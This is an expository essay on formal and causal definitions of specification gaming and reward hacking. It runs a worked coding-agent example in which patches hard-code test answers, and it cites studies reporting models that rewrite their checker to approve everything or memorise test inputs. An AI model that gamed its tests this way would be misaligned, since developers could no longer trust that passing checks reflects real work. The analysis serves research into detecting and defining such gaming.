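# Causal-path definitions of specification gaming

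## What the divergence test says and how causal diagrams are drawn

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". This definition, the one in general use, comes from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind (2020). Most examples come from reinforcement learning, where a designer writes a numerical reward and an algorithm finds, by trial and error, behaviour that collects a lot of it. Researchers in that field often use "reward hacking" to mean much the same thing.

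One of their examples is a Lego-stacking task. The designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

A surprising solution is not necessarily specification gaming. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, shocked professional players with Move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol, but the move was a better way of winning, which is what its designers hoped for. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped block and Move 37 on a single spectrum of unexpected solutions and concede that they have no objective way to tell the two kinds apart.

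Causal-path definitions try to identify specification gaming using a diagram of causes and effects that runs from the system's behaviour to its reward. The diagram marks the variable the designer cares about, and behaviour counts as gaming when it raises the reward through arrows that bypass that variable. Comparing this approach with a simpler rule that needs no diagram makes it easier to see what the diagram adds.

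### The divergence test

The simpler rule, the divergence test, classifies a behaviour as gaming if and only if the measured score has gone up and the intended outcome has not. The flipped block counts as gaming under this test because the reward rose while the number of stacked blocks stayed at zero. Move 37 does not, because AlphaGo was rewarded for winning and it won.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal statement. They work with policies. A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation, or with what probability it does each thing. Every policy π has an expected return J(π), the total reward it collects on average (later rewards may count for less). Now take two reward functions, the first a proxy that the designer can actually write down and the second the true reward. The pair is hackable,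 relative to an environment and a set of available policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable.

Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot's proxy reward covers only the attic, the proxy and true reward form a hackable pair, because cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. If the proxy covers the attic and bedroom, the pair is unhackable, even though the proxy omits the kitchen. Leaving rooms out is safe only when their combined value is no more than that of the least valuable room included.

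Both inequalities in this definition are strict, so a change that raises the proxy reward but leaves the true reward unchanged does not count. They also compare only totals, so the robot's owner sees how much proxy and true reward each policy collects but not how it collects them. The formalism lets a designer write a true reward that depends on the robot's actions as well as on the state of the house, but she would have to know already which actions she objects to.

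Researchers in 2026 still mostly use this comparison. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model some numbers and asks it for an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file that holds its answer and the file that checks it. The proxy reward is 1 if the checking file returns "true", and the true reward is 1 if a separate program verifies that the expression solves the original problem. Hacking means a proxy reward of 1 with a true reward of 0. By this count, one seven-billion-parameter model, whose earlier training data had included about 1.2% of such tricks, ended up hacking in about 96% of its attempts, nearly always by rewriting the checker so that it approved everything. But if a model finds a correct expression and also rewrites the checker, both rewards equal 1, and the definition counts the attempt as clean.

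*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies a graded form of the comparison to coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with little supervision. It has thirty programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel, each with two sets of tests. The agent can see the first set, which tests features one at a time, but never sees the second, which combines the same features as a real user would. The paper defines the "reward hacking gap" as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed, and presents it as a direct instance of Skalse's framework, with the hidden tests standing in for the true reward.

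That is a little generous, because Skalse and colleagues compare two policies, while the gap compares two scores of one program. The bigger problem is that quite different behaviour can produce the same gap. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs. Others wrote features that each worked alone but failed to share data. This looks more like poor engineering than a trick, and weaker models had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, and the size of the gap doesn't distinguish them.

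Sources differ on whether the true outcome must fall or only fail to rise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the term only to cases where optimisation favours outputs that maximise the proxy while degrading the true objective. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, also takes a rising proxy with falling task performance as the working signal, but warns that an exploit can leave task quality unchanged. In his example, an AI judge assessed how well a system's stated reasons matched. An automatic prompt revision raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favourite vocabulary, but the system's precision in finding defects, which was its task, did not change. This case meets the divergence test as stated above but not Skalse's strict inequalities.

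*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) sets outcomes aside and counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. This would cover the model that both solves the puzzle and rewrites the checker. But the researchers must specify the unintended action by hand for each of their eight test settings. In one, it is inventing a summary of an article whose file is empty, and in another, it is logging an invalid sale to meet a quota. A general rule about how a score came about would be useful, but stating one requires a way to write down how scores come about.

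### Nodes, arrows and equations

A causal graph consists of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow from X to Y means that X directly influences Y. The arrows never form a loop. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a textbook example in which a burglar or a small earthquake can set off an alarm, and the alarm makes a security company call. Because the arrows point from burglar to alarm to call, setting off the alarm by hand will lead to a call but will not cause a burglar to appear.

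An influence diagram adds an agent to such a graph by sorting the variables into three kinds. Decision nodes, drawn as blue rectangles, are what the agent chooses. Utility nodes, drawn as yellow octagons, are the quantities whose sum the agent tries to maximise. All other variables are chance nodes, drawn in white. In the paper's example, a program recommends a daily calorie intake (the decision) to improve the user's fitness (the utility). The right recommendation depends on how active the user is, a chance node the program cannot observe, so it relies on another chance node, the step count from a fitness tracker. A dotted arrow from step count to recommendation shows that the program can see the step count when it chooses. When all the arrows represent real causes, the drawing is called a causal influence diagram.

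The diagram so far shows only which variables may influence which others. Calculating anything also requires the strength and form of each influence, which a structural causal model supplies. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which each variable has its own background variable, representing everything the modeller has left out. All the chance in the model comes from these background variables. Each variable other than a decision also has a structural function, an equation that determines its value exactly from its direct causes and its background variable. The agent's policy supplies the equations for decisions, and one can then calculate every variable in order, from causes to effects.

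Take a coding agent. A program should perform ten behaviours, and its developers have written one test for each. At present the program performs two. The agent submits a patch, and its reward is the number of tests that pass afterwards. The diagram has four nodes:

- D, the decision, is the patch the agent submits. The baseline decision, d0, is to leave the program as it is.
- T is the number of the ten required behaviours that the program truly performs. This is the target variable, the one that stands for the outcome the designer wants.
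- S is the number of tests whose expected outputs the patch has hard-coded, meaning that the program recognises the test's input and returns a stored answer.
- R, the reward, is the number of tests passed. It is the utility node.

Arrows run from D to T and S, and from T and S to R. There is no arrow directly from D to R, because a patch can change the test results only by changing what the program does or which answers it has stored. A diagram for agents that can edit the tests themselves, as the models in *Countdown-Code* could, would need another arrow.

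A test passes if the behaviour is right or the answer is hard-coded. To write this as an equation, let tᵢ be 1 if the program truly performs behaviour number i and 0 if it does not, and let sᵢ be 1 if the patch has hard-coded the answer to test i and 0 otherwise. Then

T = t₁ + … + t₁₀, S = s₁ + … + s₁₀, R = max(t₁, s₁) + … + max(t₁₀, s₁₀).

The two totals alone do not determine the reward. If T is 7 and S is 3, the program passes all ten tests when the stored answers belong to the three behaviours it lacks, but only seven when they belong to behaviours it already has. Strictly, then, the nodes T and S represent the whole list of ones and zeros, and the totals summarize it.

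The equations let us define three operations exactly. The first is an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside the model. The modeller replaces that variable's equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged. Suppose the agent has stored eight answers in the program and a maintainer then removes them all. In the model, S becomes 0 whatever the agent decided, which cuts the arrow from D to S, while T keeps the value the patch gave it. This intervention is written do(S = 0).

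A counterfactual concerns one occasion. Suppose a patch with ten sound behaviours passed only nine tests because a fault on the testing machine spoiled the fourth test. To work out whether a patch with eight stored answers would have done better on that run, we keep the background variables as they were, including the fault, swap in the other decision and recompute. That patch also passes nine tests. When there are no such faults, as in the example from here on, we can compute a counterfactual just by putting a different decision into the equations.

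A nested counterfactual combines the effects of different decisions in one calculation. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a recommendation system's posts affect a user's clicks directly, because some posts are more clickable, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. One can compute how many clicks the default post would get if the user held the opinions that another post would have produced. No one can observe this combination, but the equations determine its value, and it isolates the other post's effect through opinions. Everitt and colleagues developed this method to identify which variables an agent gains from influencing. They call this kind of incentive an instrumental control incentive.

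A directed path is a chain of arrows that leads from one node to another, with each arrow followed in the direction it points. A directed path from the decision to the reward is called a route. The coding diagram has two routes, D → T → R and D → S → R. The second is a bypass route because it reaches the reward without passing through the target.

### Four patches that all pass every test

The agent could reach the top score in several ways. Patch A repairs the eight missing behaviours. Patch B repairs nothing and hard-codes the answers to the eight failing tests. Patch C repairs five and hard-codes the other three. Patch D repairs all eight and hard-codes the same eight answers on top, so that the program handles every input properly but returns a stored answer whenever it meets one of those eight test inputs. (D is also the letter for the decision, hence "patch D" for this one.)

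| | Behaviours truly performed (T) | Answers hard-coded (S) | Tests passed (R) | Rise in T | Rise in R | Gaming, by the divergence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program untouched (d0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | – | – | – |
| Patch A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | no |
| Patch B | 2 | 8 | 10 | 0 | 8 | yes |
| Patch C | 7 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 8 | no |
| Patch D | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 8 | no |

The divergence test flags patch B and nothing else. In the other three cases the score rose and so did the outcome.

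Under Skalse's definition, the test score R and the target T are an unhackable pair if the agent's only options are the five rows of the table. R differs only between the untouched program and the patches, and no patch performs fewer behaviours than the untouched program, so no move raises one quantity while lowering the other. Even patch B doesn't make the pair hackable, because it leaves T at 2. But the pair becomes hackable, without any new patch, if the agent can also toss a coin and submit patch A on heads and nothing on tails. The coin toss averages six behaviours and six passed tests, while patch B passes more tests (10) and performs fewer behaviours (2).

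The coin toss is an instance of a general argument by Skalse and colleagues. Suppose two reward functions, neither of them constant, never strictly disagree about any two policies. Take a policy that is best on both and one that is worst on both, and consider all the lotteries between them. Any third policy scores the same on the first reward as a lottery with some chance α of the best policy, and the same on the second reward as a lottery with some chance β. If α and β differ, the lottery halfway between those two beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which contradicts the assumption. (For patch B, α is 1 and β is 0, so the halfway lottery is the fair coin.) α and β must therefore be equal, and the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues extend this result to any set of policies that contains every small variation on at least one of its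 members. On such a set, a proxy either reproduces the true ranking exactly or is hackable.

When the set of policies is finite, as in the five rows, there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward, except in a degenerate case that the original theorem overlooked. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) rules out that case with an extra condition.

This result can't be used to sort patches, because hackability is a property of a pair of reward functions and a set of options. If that set is rich enough, nearly every imperfect test suite is hackable, whether the agent submits patch A or patch B. Skalse and colleagues are clear that a hackable pair does not guarantee that hacking will happen. The divergence test does at least classify individual patches.

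The test gives odd results for patches C and D. Five of patch C's eight extra passes are genuine and three are faked, yet the patch passes the divergence test because of the genuine ones. Patch D is harder to classify because the developers have received everything they asked for, and one could reasonably say that no gaming took place. But it contains all of patch B's cheat, and the damage will show up later. A test with a stored answer passes whatever the code behind it does, so if next month's update breaks one of those eight behaviours, the test suite will still pass. The divergence test cannot distinguish patch D from patch A because T and R have the same values under both, and only S differs.

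## Gaming as a higher score with an unchanged target

One can use a causal diagram to compute how an agent's decision affected the target. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) define gaming this way in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, although they study people rather than AI systems. A bank that scores loan applicants or a company that filters job applications by computer gives applicants a reason to change whatever the result depends on. Researchers call this problem strategic classification.

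Early work on strategic classification, starting with a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, treated every change people make to raise their scores as gaming. A loan applicant's file changes, but her chance of repaying the loan does not. Podimata (2025) points out in a survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, that this is often wrong. Studying longer makes a student better prepared for university, while switching schools to get a better class rank does not. Podimata credits Miller and colleagues with the first formal link between this distinction and causal models.

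They treat a person's adaptation as an intervention in a structural causal model. Gaming changes the prediction but not the true label, which is the fact being predicted, while improvement changes both. In the notation of the coding example, D is the change a person makes to her features (the facts about her that the rule uses), d0 is no change, R is her score and T is her true label.

### The best response and the label after it

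What a rule leads to depends on what people do about it, so the definition needs a model of the people. Miller and colleagues assume that a person with features x knows the rule f and chooses the change d that maximises

f(x + d) − c(d; x),

which is her new score minus the cost of the change. This choice is her best response, d\*. Their theorems need only an approximate version, in which she secures some fixed fraction of the best net score available to her.

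Their running example is a software company that scores job applicants partly on their contributions to open-source projects. Let X be an applicant's open-source work and T her engineering skill, both measured relative to the average applicant. Suppose that in past data the best guess of skill, given x units of open-source work, is x/2, and the company uses this guess as its score. If adding d units of work costs the applicant d²/8, her best response is to add two units, which raises her score by 1 and costs her ½.

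Whether skill rises too depends on which of two causal models produced the data:

- In the skill-first world, skilled people contribute more. T has variance 1, and X equals T plus independent noise of variance 1.
- In the work-first world, contributing makes people skilled. X has variance 2, and T equals X/2 plus independent noise of variance ½.

If all the noise follows a normal distribution, the two worlds produce the same joint distribution of X and T, so no one can distinguish them using any amount of past data. But adding two units of open-source work leaves skill unchanged in the skill-first world, because the arrow runs from T to X, and raises it by 1 in the work-first world. The same response to the same rule, with the same rise in score, is therefore gaming in the skill-first world and improvement in the work-first world.

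To find a particular person's label after she adapts, we compute a counterfactual with her own background variables. For example, an applicant in the work-first world with x = 2 might have skill half a point below what her work would suggest, for reasons not in any file. When she adapts, her skill goes from 0.5 to 1.5. The company sees only that x = 2, so it has to average over everyone who could have that file, and their average skill goes from 1 to 2. Miller and colleagues condition on the original features in this way because a person chooses her response based on them.

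Write T(d) for the label a person would have if her decision were d. The improvement that a rule f brings about is then

I(f) = E[T(d\*) − T(d0)],

where the average runs over the whole population. If I(f) is above zero, Miller and colleagues say that the rule incentivises improvement. Otherwise they say that it incentivises gaming. A second version does the same for people with a given set of features:

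I(f; x) = E[T(d\*) − T(d0) | X = x].

In the hiring example every applicant adds two units, so both versions equal 1 in the work-first world and 0 in the skill-first world.

The "otherwise" case is broader than the informal definition of gaming. A rule that gives all applicants the same score induces no one to do anything, so I(f) = 0 and the rule formally incentivises gaming, even though nobody's score has changed. A rule that makes people worse at their jobs also counts as incentivising gaming. The formula separates rules that produce improvement from rules that don't, so to call a response gaming, one must also check that R went up.

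### One diagram, three outcomes

There is a tempting shortcut, which is to look at whether the rule depends on features that cause the label or on features that merely accompany it. Miller and colleagues give a small example in which this fails. It has two features, X and Z, with

X = U₁, T = X + U₂, Z = T + U₃,

where the three U's are independent standard normal noise. X causes the label and Z is an effect of it, as an interview performance might be an effect of skill. The rule uses only Z, and the score is simply z.

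A person can change X by some amount a and Z by some amount b, at a cost of

½(C₁₁a² + 2C₁₂ab + C₂₂b²),

where the three coefficients satisfy C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² = 1. She maximises b minus this cost. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives C₁₁a + C₁₂b = 0 and C₁₂a + C₂₂b = 1, and the solution is a = −C₁₂ and b = C₁₁. The label moves one for one with X, so I(f) = −C₁₂.

| Costs of changing X and Z | C₁₁ | C₂₂ | C₁₂ | Change in X | Change in Z | Rise in score | Cost paid | Change in true label |
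|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising both together is cheap | 1 | 2 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | ½ | +1 |
| Costs are independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Raising both together is expensive | 1 | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 | 1 | ½ | −1 |

The diagram, the rule, the rise in score and its cost are the same in all three rows, but the true label rises, stays the same or falls. When C₁₂ is −1, raising only Z by 1 would cost 1, and raising X as well lowers the cost to ½, so the person improves because that is the least costly way to get a better score. When C₁₂ is +1, the least costly way involves letting X fall. For instance, time spent rehearsing for interviews may come out of time spent programming.

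So the diagram alone does not determine whether gaming occurs. It shows that a person can affect the score by changing Z directly, which is possible in every row, but only the costs determine how doing so affects the label.

The verdict also depends on how the modeller represents a change to a feature. Miller and colleagues let the person set Z to a value, which overrides the effects of X and T on it. *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* (Yan, Gupta and Lipton, 2023) uses soft interventions, where a person's effort adds to what the causes already produce. For example, a student who takes more mathematics courses also does better in exams that depend on mathematics. With the table's independent costs, this reverses the verdict, because each unit of X now also raises Z by a unit. The best response therefore raises X by 1, and the label rises by 1, where before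 it did not change.

In Yan and colleagues' example, X causes the label T with strength 1, and T causes Z with strength α. The rule rewards Z, and a person can change X by a and Z directly by b, as long as a² + b² is at most 1. Her best response is to make the ratio of a to b equal to α. If α is 0.1, she puts nearly all her effort into changing Z directly, and T rises by about 0.1. If α is 10, T rises by about 0.995, close to the maximum of 1 that any rule could achieve. Yan and colleagues use this to explain why PhD admissions rely so much on recommendation letters. Letters are an effect of research ability, not a cause, but an applicant who wants better letters may find it easiest to do better research.

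### Why rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Suppose the company wants a rule with I(f) above zero, and it knows the joint distribution of features and label and what each change costs people. Miller and colleagues prove that any procedure that takes these two inputs and returns such a rule, or "Fail" if none exists, could be used to discover causal structure.

The proof starts from a causal graph without arrowheads, so we know which variables are directly linked but not which one is the cause. It takes one link, between A and B, and treats B as the label. It then defines a cost function under which changing A has zero cost and changing anything else costs more than any score is worth. Finally, it applies the procedure to find a rule that improves B.

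If B causes A, changing A cannot change B, because that would require a path of arrows from A back to B, and causal graphs contain no loops. The procedure must then return "Fail". If A causes B, setting A to some value will raise B on average, so a rule that gives a reward of 1 to anyone who moves A to that value will bring about improvement. That value can depend on the person's starting value of A, so the proof adds an unchanged copy of A to the features that the rule can use. The procedure's answer therefore shows which way the arrow points, and calling it once for each link gives the direction of every arrow in the graph.

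If open-source work takes no effort to change and everything else is prohibitively hard to change, the right answer is a rule in the work-first world and "Fail" in the skill-first world. But a procedure gets the same data and the same effort requirements in both worlds, so no procedure can be right in both on those inputs alone. The company also needs an experiment or some outside knowledge of how people become good engineers.

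The proof assumes that whenever A causes B, some change to A raises B on average. Miller and colleagues show that this holds, under mild technical conditions, in models where each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise. It can fail in other models. For example, if B equals A multiplied by a random factor that averages zero, A affects B in every individual case, but no change to A changes B's average.

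They prove a matching result for cost functions. Several earlier papers had assumed that a change has a cost only if it raises a person's true label, and that bigger improvements cost more. Anyone who can write down such a function already has the causal knowledge. In a linear model, the costs of slightly raising and slightly lowering each feature are enough to show which features cause the label and in which direction.

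Anyone who succeeds in rewarding improvement must have solved a causal problem on the way, whether or not they describe it that way. This makes the task "at least as hard as causal discovery", though Miller and colleagues say that these are "not hardness results per se". The only barrier they identify is the familiar one that data without experiments often leave the direction of causation undetermined.

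### Learning the graph, or assuming it

The theorem concerns a company that must choose its rule once, but Yan and colleagues consider one that can publish a rule, see how people respond and then publish another. A rule that rewards a single feature induces people to change that feature and perhaps its causes, but never its effects. By comparing the data before and after each rule, the company can find a variable with no undiscovered causes, work out the direction of its links, set it aside and repeat. With n features and suitable costs, n rules are enough to recover the whole graph. The method requires that no hidden variable causes two of the others, that the company knows which variables have a direct link, and that the people responding know the full causal graph, which job applicants probably don't.

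Yan and colleagues also find a case where the company can try rules and measure the true outcome instead of learning the causal graph. If all effects and costs are linear, it needs to try at most 2n rules to find the best available trade-offs between predicting accurately and producing improvement. This doesn't contradict Miller and colleagues, whose hypothetical procedure has no data on what happens after a rule takes effect.

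In *Causal Strategic Classification*, Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023) distinguish the fact that the label can change from the wish that it change for the better, two things that work on improvement tends to conflate. An employer who cares only about accurate predictions has to anticipate a change in either direction. Horowitz and Rosenfeld divide what matters about a person into observed causes of the label, observed features that only correlate with it, and unobserved causes. If a rule uses only correlated features, people's files change but their labels don't, so the old relation between file and label no longer holds. If it uses only observed causes, and the unobserved causes are independent of them, the relation still holds and only the mix of files changes. In the hiring example, after everyone adds two units, the score x/2 is still right on average in the work-first world but overstates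 everyone's skill by 1 in the skill-first world.

A rule that uses only causes can become more accurate when people adapt to it. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, consider a bank that observes income, which helps to cause repayment, and education, which in their example correlates with repayment only through social background. For middling incomes, repayment depends on things the bank can't see. The bank can set the income threshold above this uncertain zone. Applicants who raise their incomes enough to pass will then repay, and if everyone in the zone can do this, the bank's error falls to zero. If the rule also counted education, applicants could get the loan by putting effort into education, which doesn't help them repay it. The result depends on the uncertain zone having an upper edge that people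 can reach, which is far from guaranteed.

All of this requires knowing which features are causes. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, object that this is often unknown, and they drop the division into causal and non-causal features. They assume instead that the relation between features and label in the original data still holds after people adapt, so that someone who moves from x to x′ acquires the same chance of a good outcome as people who were at x′ all along. This assumes the work-first world. In the skill-first world, it would mean counting each applicant as having gained one point of skill when she had gained none. Shrivastava and colleagues say that their assumption suits features that represent real investments or credentials rather than mere signals, but deciding which features those are also requires a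 causal judgement. Miller and colleagues had made much the same point about earlier papers, describing a fixed function from features to true quality as the strongest possible causal model.

### What the total effect leaves out

I(f) is the divergence test restated as a claim about an intervention. The divergence test compares the outcome before and after the company's rule, so if engineers are getting better anyway because the tools they learn on have improved, their improvement looks like an effect of the rule. I(f) compares people's skill with what it would have been had they not responded to the rule, so it is a treatment effect of the kind that medical trials estimate. The company could check the claim by announcing the rule to a random half of its future applicants and later measuring the skill of both halves, provided that someone can measure T.

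Much less can be inferred without a measurement of T. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) studies American health insurers, which report their customers' diagnoses to the government and receive more money for sicker customers. The paper represents each insurer's reluctance to exaggerate as a number and shows that reported diagnoses alone can only put a lower bound on it. In the paper's example, one insurer reports a condition in 10% of its customers when 5% have it, and another reports it in about 14% when 12% have it. Ranking insurers by this bound would make the second look like the worse offender, although it exaggerates far less.

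One can recover a ranking by estimating how each insurer would have reported on the other's customers. This works only if the records capture every relevant difference between customers and all remaining differences in reporting are due to gaming. In simulations with twenty agents, auditing the top seven in the ranking caught 86% of the five worst offenders, compared with 52% for a standard method that looks for outliers. Because private insurers' claims are hard to get, Chang and colleagues tested the method on real data from healthcare providers instead. They used claims from Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans aged 65 and over, and treated each state as one agent. The ranking correlated only weakly with the presence of for-profit providers, at most 0.29, and many of the correlations were not statistically significant.

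Averaging can also hide gaming. If a coding agent submits patch A in one run out of ten and patch B in the other nine, the number of required behaviours rises by 0.8 on average. I(f) is then positive, so the test suite counts as a rule that incentivises improvement, although nine runs in ten are pure cheating. I(f; x), the version for people with given features, works better when cheats and honest people have different initial features, but it still averages over everyone with the same features. In the model where the label is a feature multiplied by a random factor, raising that feature raises some people's labels and lowers others', so I(f; x) is zero even though everyone's label changed.

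Even for a single person with no uncertainty, T(d\*) − T(d0) is a total effect, meaning the whole change in the target that the decision causes by any path. For the coding agent, this is the number of behaviours repaired. Patch B repairs none and counts as gaming. Patches C and D repair 5 and 8, so both count as improvement, as they did under the divergence test. Moving to a causal model changes nothing here, because the formula uses the model only to compute T and does not depend on how the reward came about.

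The first row of the cost table has the same defect in a less obvious form. The person raises X and Z together and her true label goes up by 1, so the rule counts as a success. But the score depends only on Z, which she sets by her own effort, so she would have got the same score if her label had not changed. Under the model as written, the improvement is a by-product of the lowest-cost way to change Z and contributes nothing to the reward.

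Chen, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Linear Classifiers that Encourage Constructive Adaptation*, classify adaptation by which feature a person changes. Changing an "improvable" feature changes the true outcome, while changing a "manipulable" one doesn't. They compare improving one's coding skills with memorising the answers to coding problems, which is close to the difference between patch A and patch B. They prove that if a linear rule gives any weight to a manipulable feature, almost everyone who adapts will change that feature, so the only sure way to prevent manipulation is to leave such features out.

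This classification requires the designer to sort the features in advance and to count those whose effect is unknown as manipulable. Chen and colleagues also assume that the cost of changing an improvable feature never depends on what one does to a manipulable one, which rules out the first and last rows of the cost table. The approach does stop patches C and D from passing as clean, since both contain stored answers. But its verdict is only yes or no, so it doesn't reflect that five of patch C's eight extra passes were legitimate.

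## Splitting a reward into the part that runs through the target and the part that does not

To credit patch C for its five genuine passes and count the three stored answers against it, we have to divide its reward between two routes. A similar problem arises in employment law, where an applicant's sex can influence hiring through qualifications, but a discrimination case depends on whether it also influences the decision directly. Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001) defines this direct influence precisely with a thought experiment. Employers treat men's applications as though they came from women, while the men's qualifications stay the same. Any change in how many men the employers hire is the direct effect of sex.

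For an AI agent, the decision corresponds to sex, the reward to hiring, and the target to qualifications. If the decision raises the reward while the target stays unchanged, the gain must have come through a path that bypasses the target.

### Direct, indirect and path-specific effects

Write R(d) for the reward if the agent takes decision d, T(d) for the value the target then has, and R(d, t) for the reward if the agent takes d while an intervention sets the target to t. The total effect of taking d instead of the baseline d0 is E[R(d)] − E[R(d0)]. The direct effect is

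DE(d0 → d) = E[R(d, T(d0))] − E[R(d0)].

The direct effect is the change in average reward when the agent takes d instead of d0 but the target keeps the value it would have had under d0. The first term is a nested counterfactual. The average is over the background variables, which have the same values in both terms.

The indirect effect is harder to isolate. One can shut off the route through the target by holding the target still, but there may be no variable to hold still on the other route, if the diagram has a plain arrow from decision to reward. Pearl's solution is to leave the decision at its baseline and move only the target:

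IE(d0 → d) = E[R(d0, T(d))] − E[R(d0)].

For the coding agent, this is the gain that would have resulted if the agent had submitted nothing and someone else had made exactly the genuine repairs in its patch.

A simpler definition would hold the target at a fixed value t and compare R(d, t) with R(d0, t). Pearl calls this the controlled direct effect, and it depends on t. For patch D it is 8 if the program performs only its present two behaviours, 3 if it performs patch C's seven, and 0 if it performs all ten. DE as defined above, which Pearl calls the natural direct effect, doesn't require choosing t because it uses the model's value T(d0).

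Both effects are special cases of the path-specific effect, which works for any set of routes. Choose a set g of arrows in the diagram. Then make a copy of the model in which each variable receives new values along the arrows in g, and along all other arrows receives the values it would have had under d0. If R_g is the reward in this copy,

PSE_g(d0 → d) = E[R_g(d)] − E[R(d0)].

Choosing the route D → S → R in the coding example turns the reward equation into

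R = max(t₁(d0), s₁) + … + max(t₁₀(d0), s₁₀),

where tᵢ(d0) is 1 if the untouched program performs behaviour i. The result is the direct effect. Choosing D → T → R instead sets every sᵢ to its baseline value of 0 and gives the indirect effect.

The general version is useful when there are several bypass routes. Suppose the agent can also loosen a test so that it accepts any output. A patch that hard-codes four answers and loosens the other four failing tests has a direct effect of 8 and a path-specific effect of 4 through each route.

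### The four patches again

These definitions suggest that an act games the specification to the extent that its gain in reward is a direct effect, meaning one that does not pass through the target. Researchers who build reward models, which are learned programs that score a chatbot's answers, already draw the problem this way. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) diagrams a desired path to the reward from the factors that matter and a spurious path from factors such as length and style, and it attributes reward hacking to the spurious path. The direct effect measures how much of the gain in reward comes through the spurious path.

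| | R(d0) | R(d, T(d0)): target held at baseline | R(d0, T(d)): only the target moves | R(d) | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 2 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Patch B | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Patch C | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Patch D | 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The third column shows patch C with the five repairs undone and the three stored answers kept, so five tests pass. The fourth column shows it with the repairs kept and the stored answers removed, so seven pass.

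Splitting the reward gives a quantity instead of a verdict. Patch C, which the divergence test could only classify as clean, gets three of its eight extra passes through the bypass route. The split also distinguishes patches A and D, which looked alike before.

The split also resolves some cases where the total effect gave the wrong answer. In the first row of Miller and colleagues' cost table, where the person's improvement is only a by-product, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 0. In the example of recommendation letters, where effort can go into research or straight into the letters, the share of the gain that bypasses research ability is 1/(1 + α²), where α is how strongly ability affects the letters. This share is about 99% when α is 0.1 and about 1% when α is 10. The agent that submits patch A in one run out of ten and patch B in the other nine has an average direct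 effect of 7.2 tests out of 8.

One might resist the criterion in the case of patch D. Ward, Everitt and colleagues, in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, describe reward hacking as optimising a misspecified objective "without doing the intended task", and the usual definition of specification gaming has a similar clause. Patch D does the intended task, so calling it gaming extends the term to behaviour that does the task but would have scored just as well without doing it. There is a good reason to extend the term, since the developers now have eight tests that cannot detect a fault. But someone who cares only about today's outcome can accept how the reward was split and still decline to call patch D gaming.

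### When either cause is enough

Patch D's direct and indirect effects add up to 16, twice the total effect, because the stored answers and the repairs are each enough to pass a test. Each would raise the score by 8 without the other, and together they also raise it by 8, because a test can pass only once.

The identity that always holds uses the reverse change, from d back to d0:

TE(d0 → d) = DE(d0 → d) − IE(d → d0).

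The reverse indirect effect is IE(d → d0) = E[R(d, T(d0))] − E[R(d)]. Subtracting it from the direct effect cancels the nested counterfactual and leaves E[R(d)] − E[R(d0)], which is the total effect. For patch D, the reverse indirect effect is the change in reward from keeping the stored answers but removing the repairs. All ten tests still pass, so it is 10 − 10 = 0, and the total effect is 8 − 0 = 8. For patch C, the reverse indirect effect is 5 − 10 = −5, and the total effect is 3 − (−5) = 8. In a linear model, reversing a change reverses its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total, but they need not do so here because the maximum in the reward equation is not linear.

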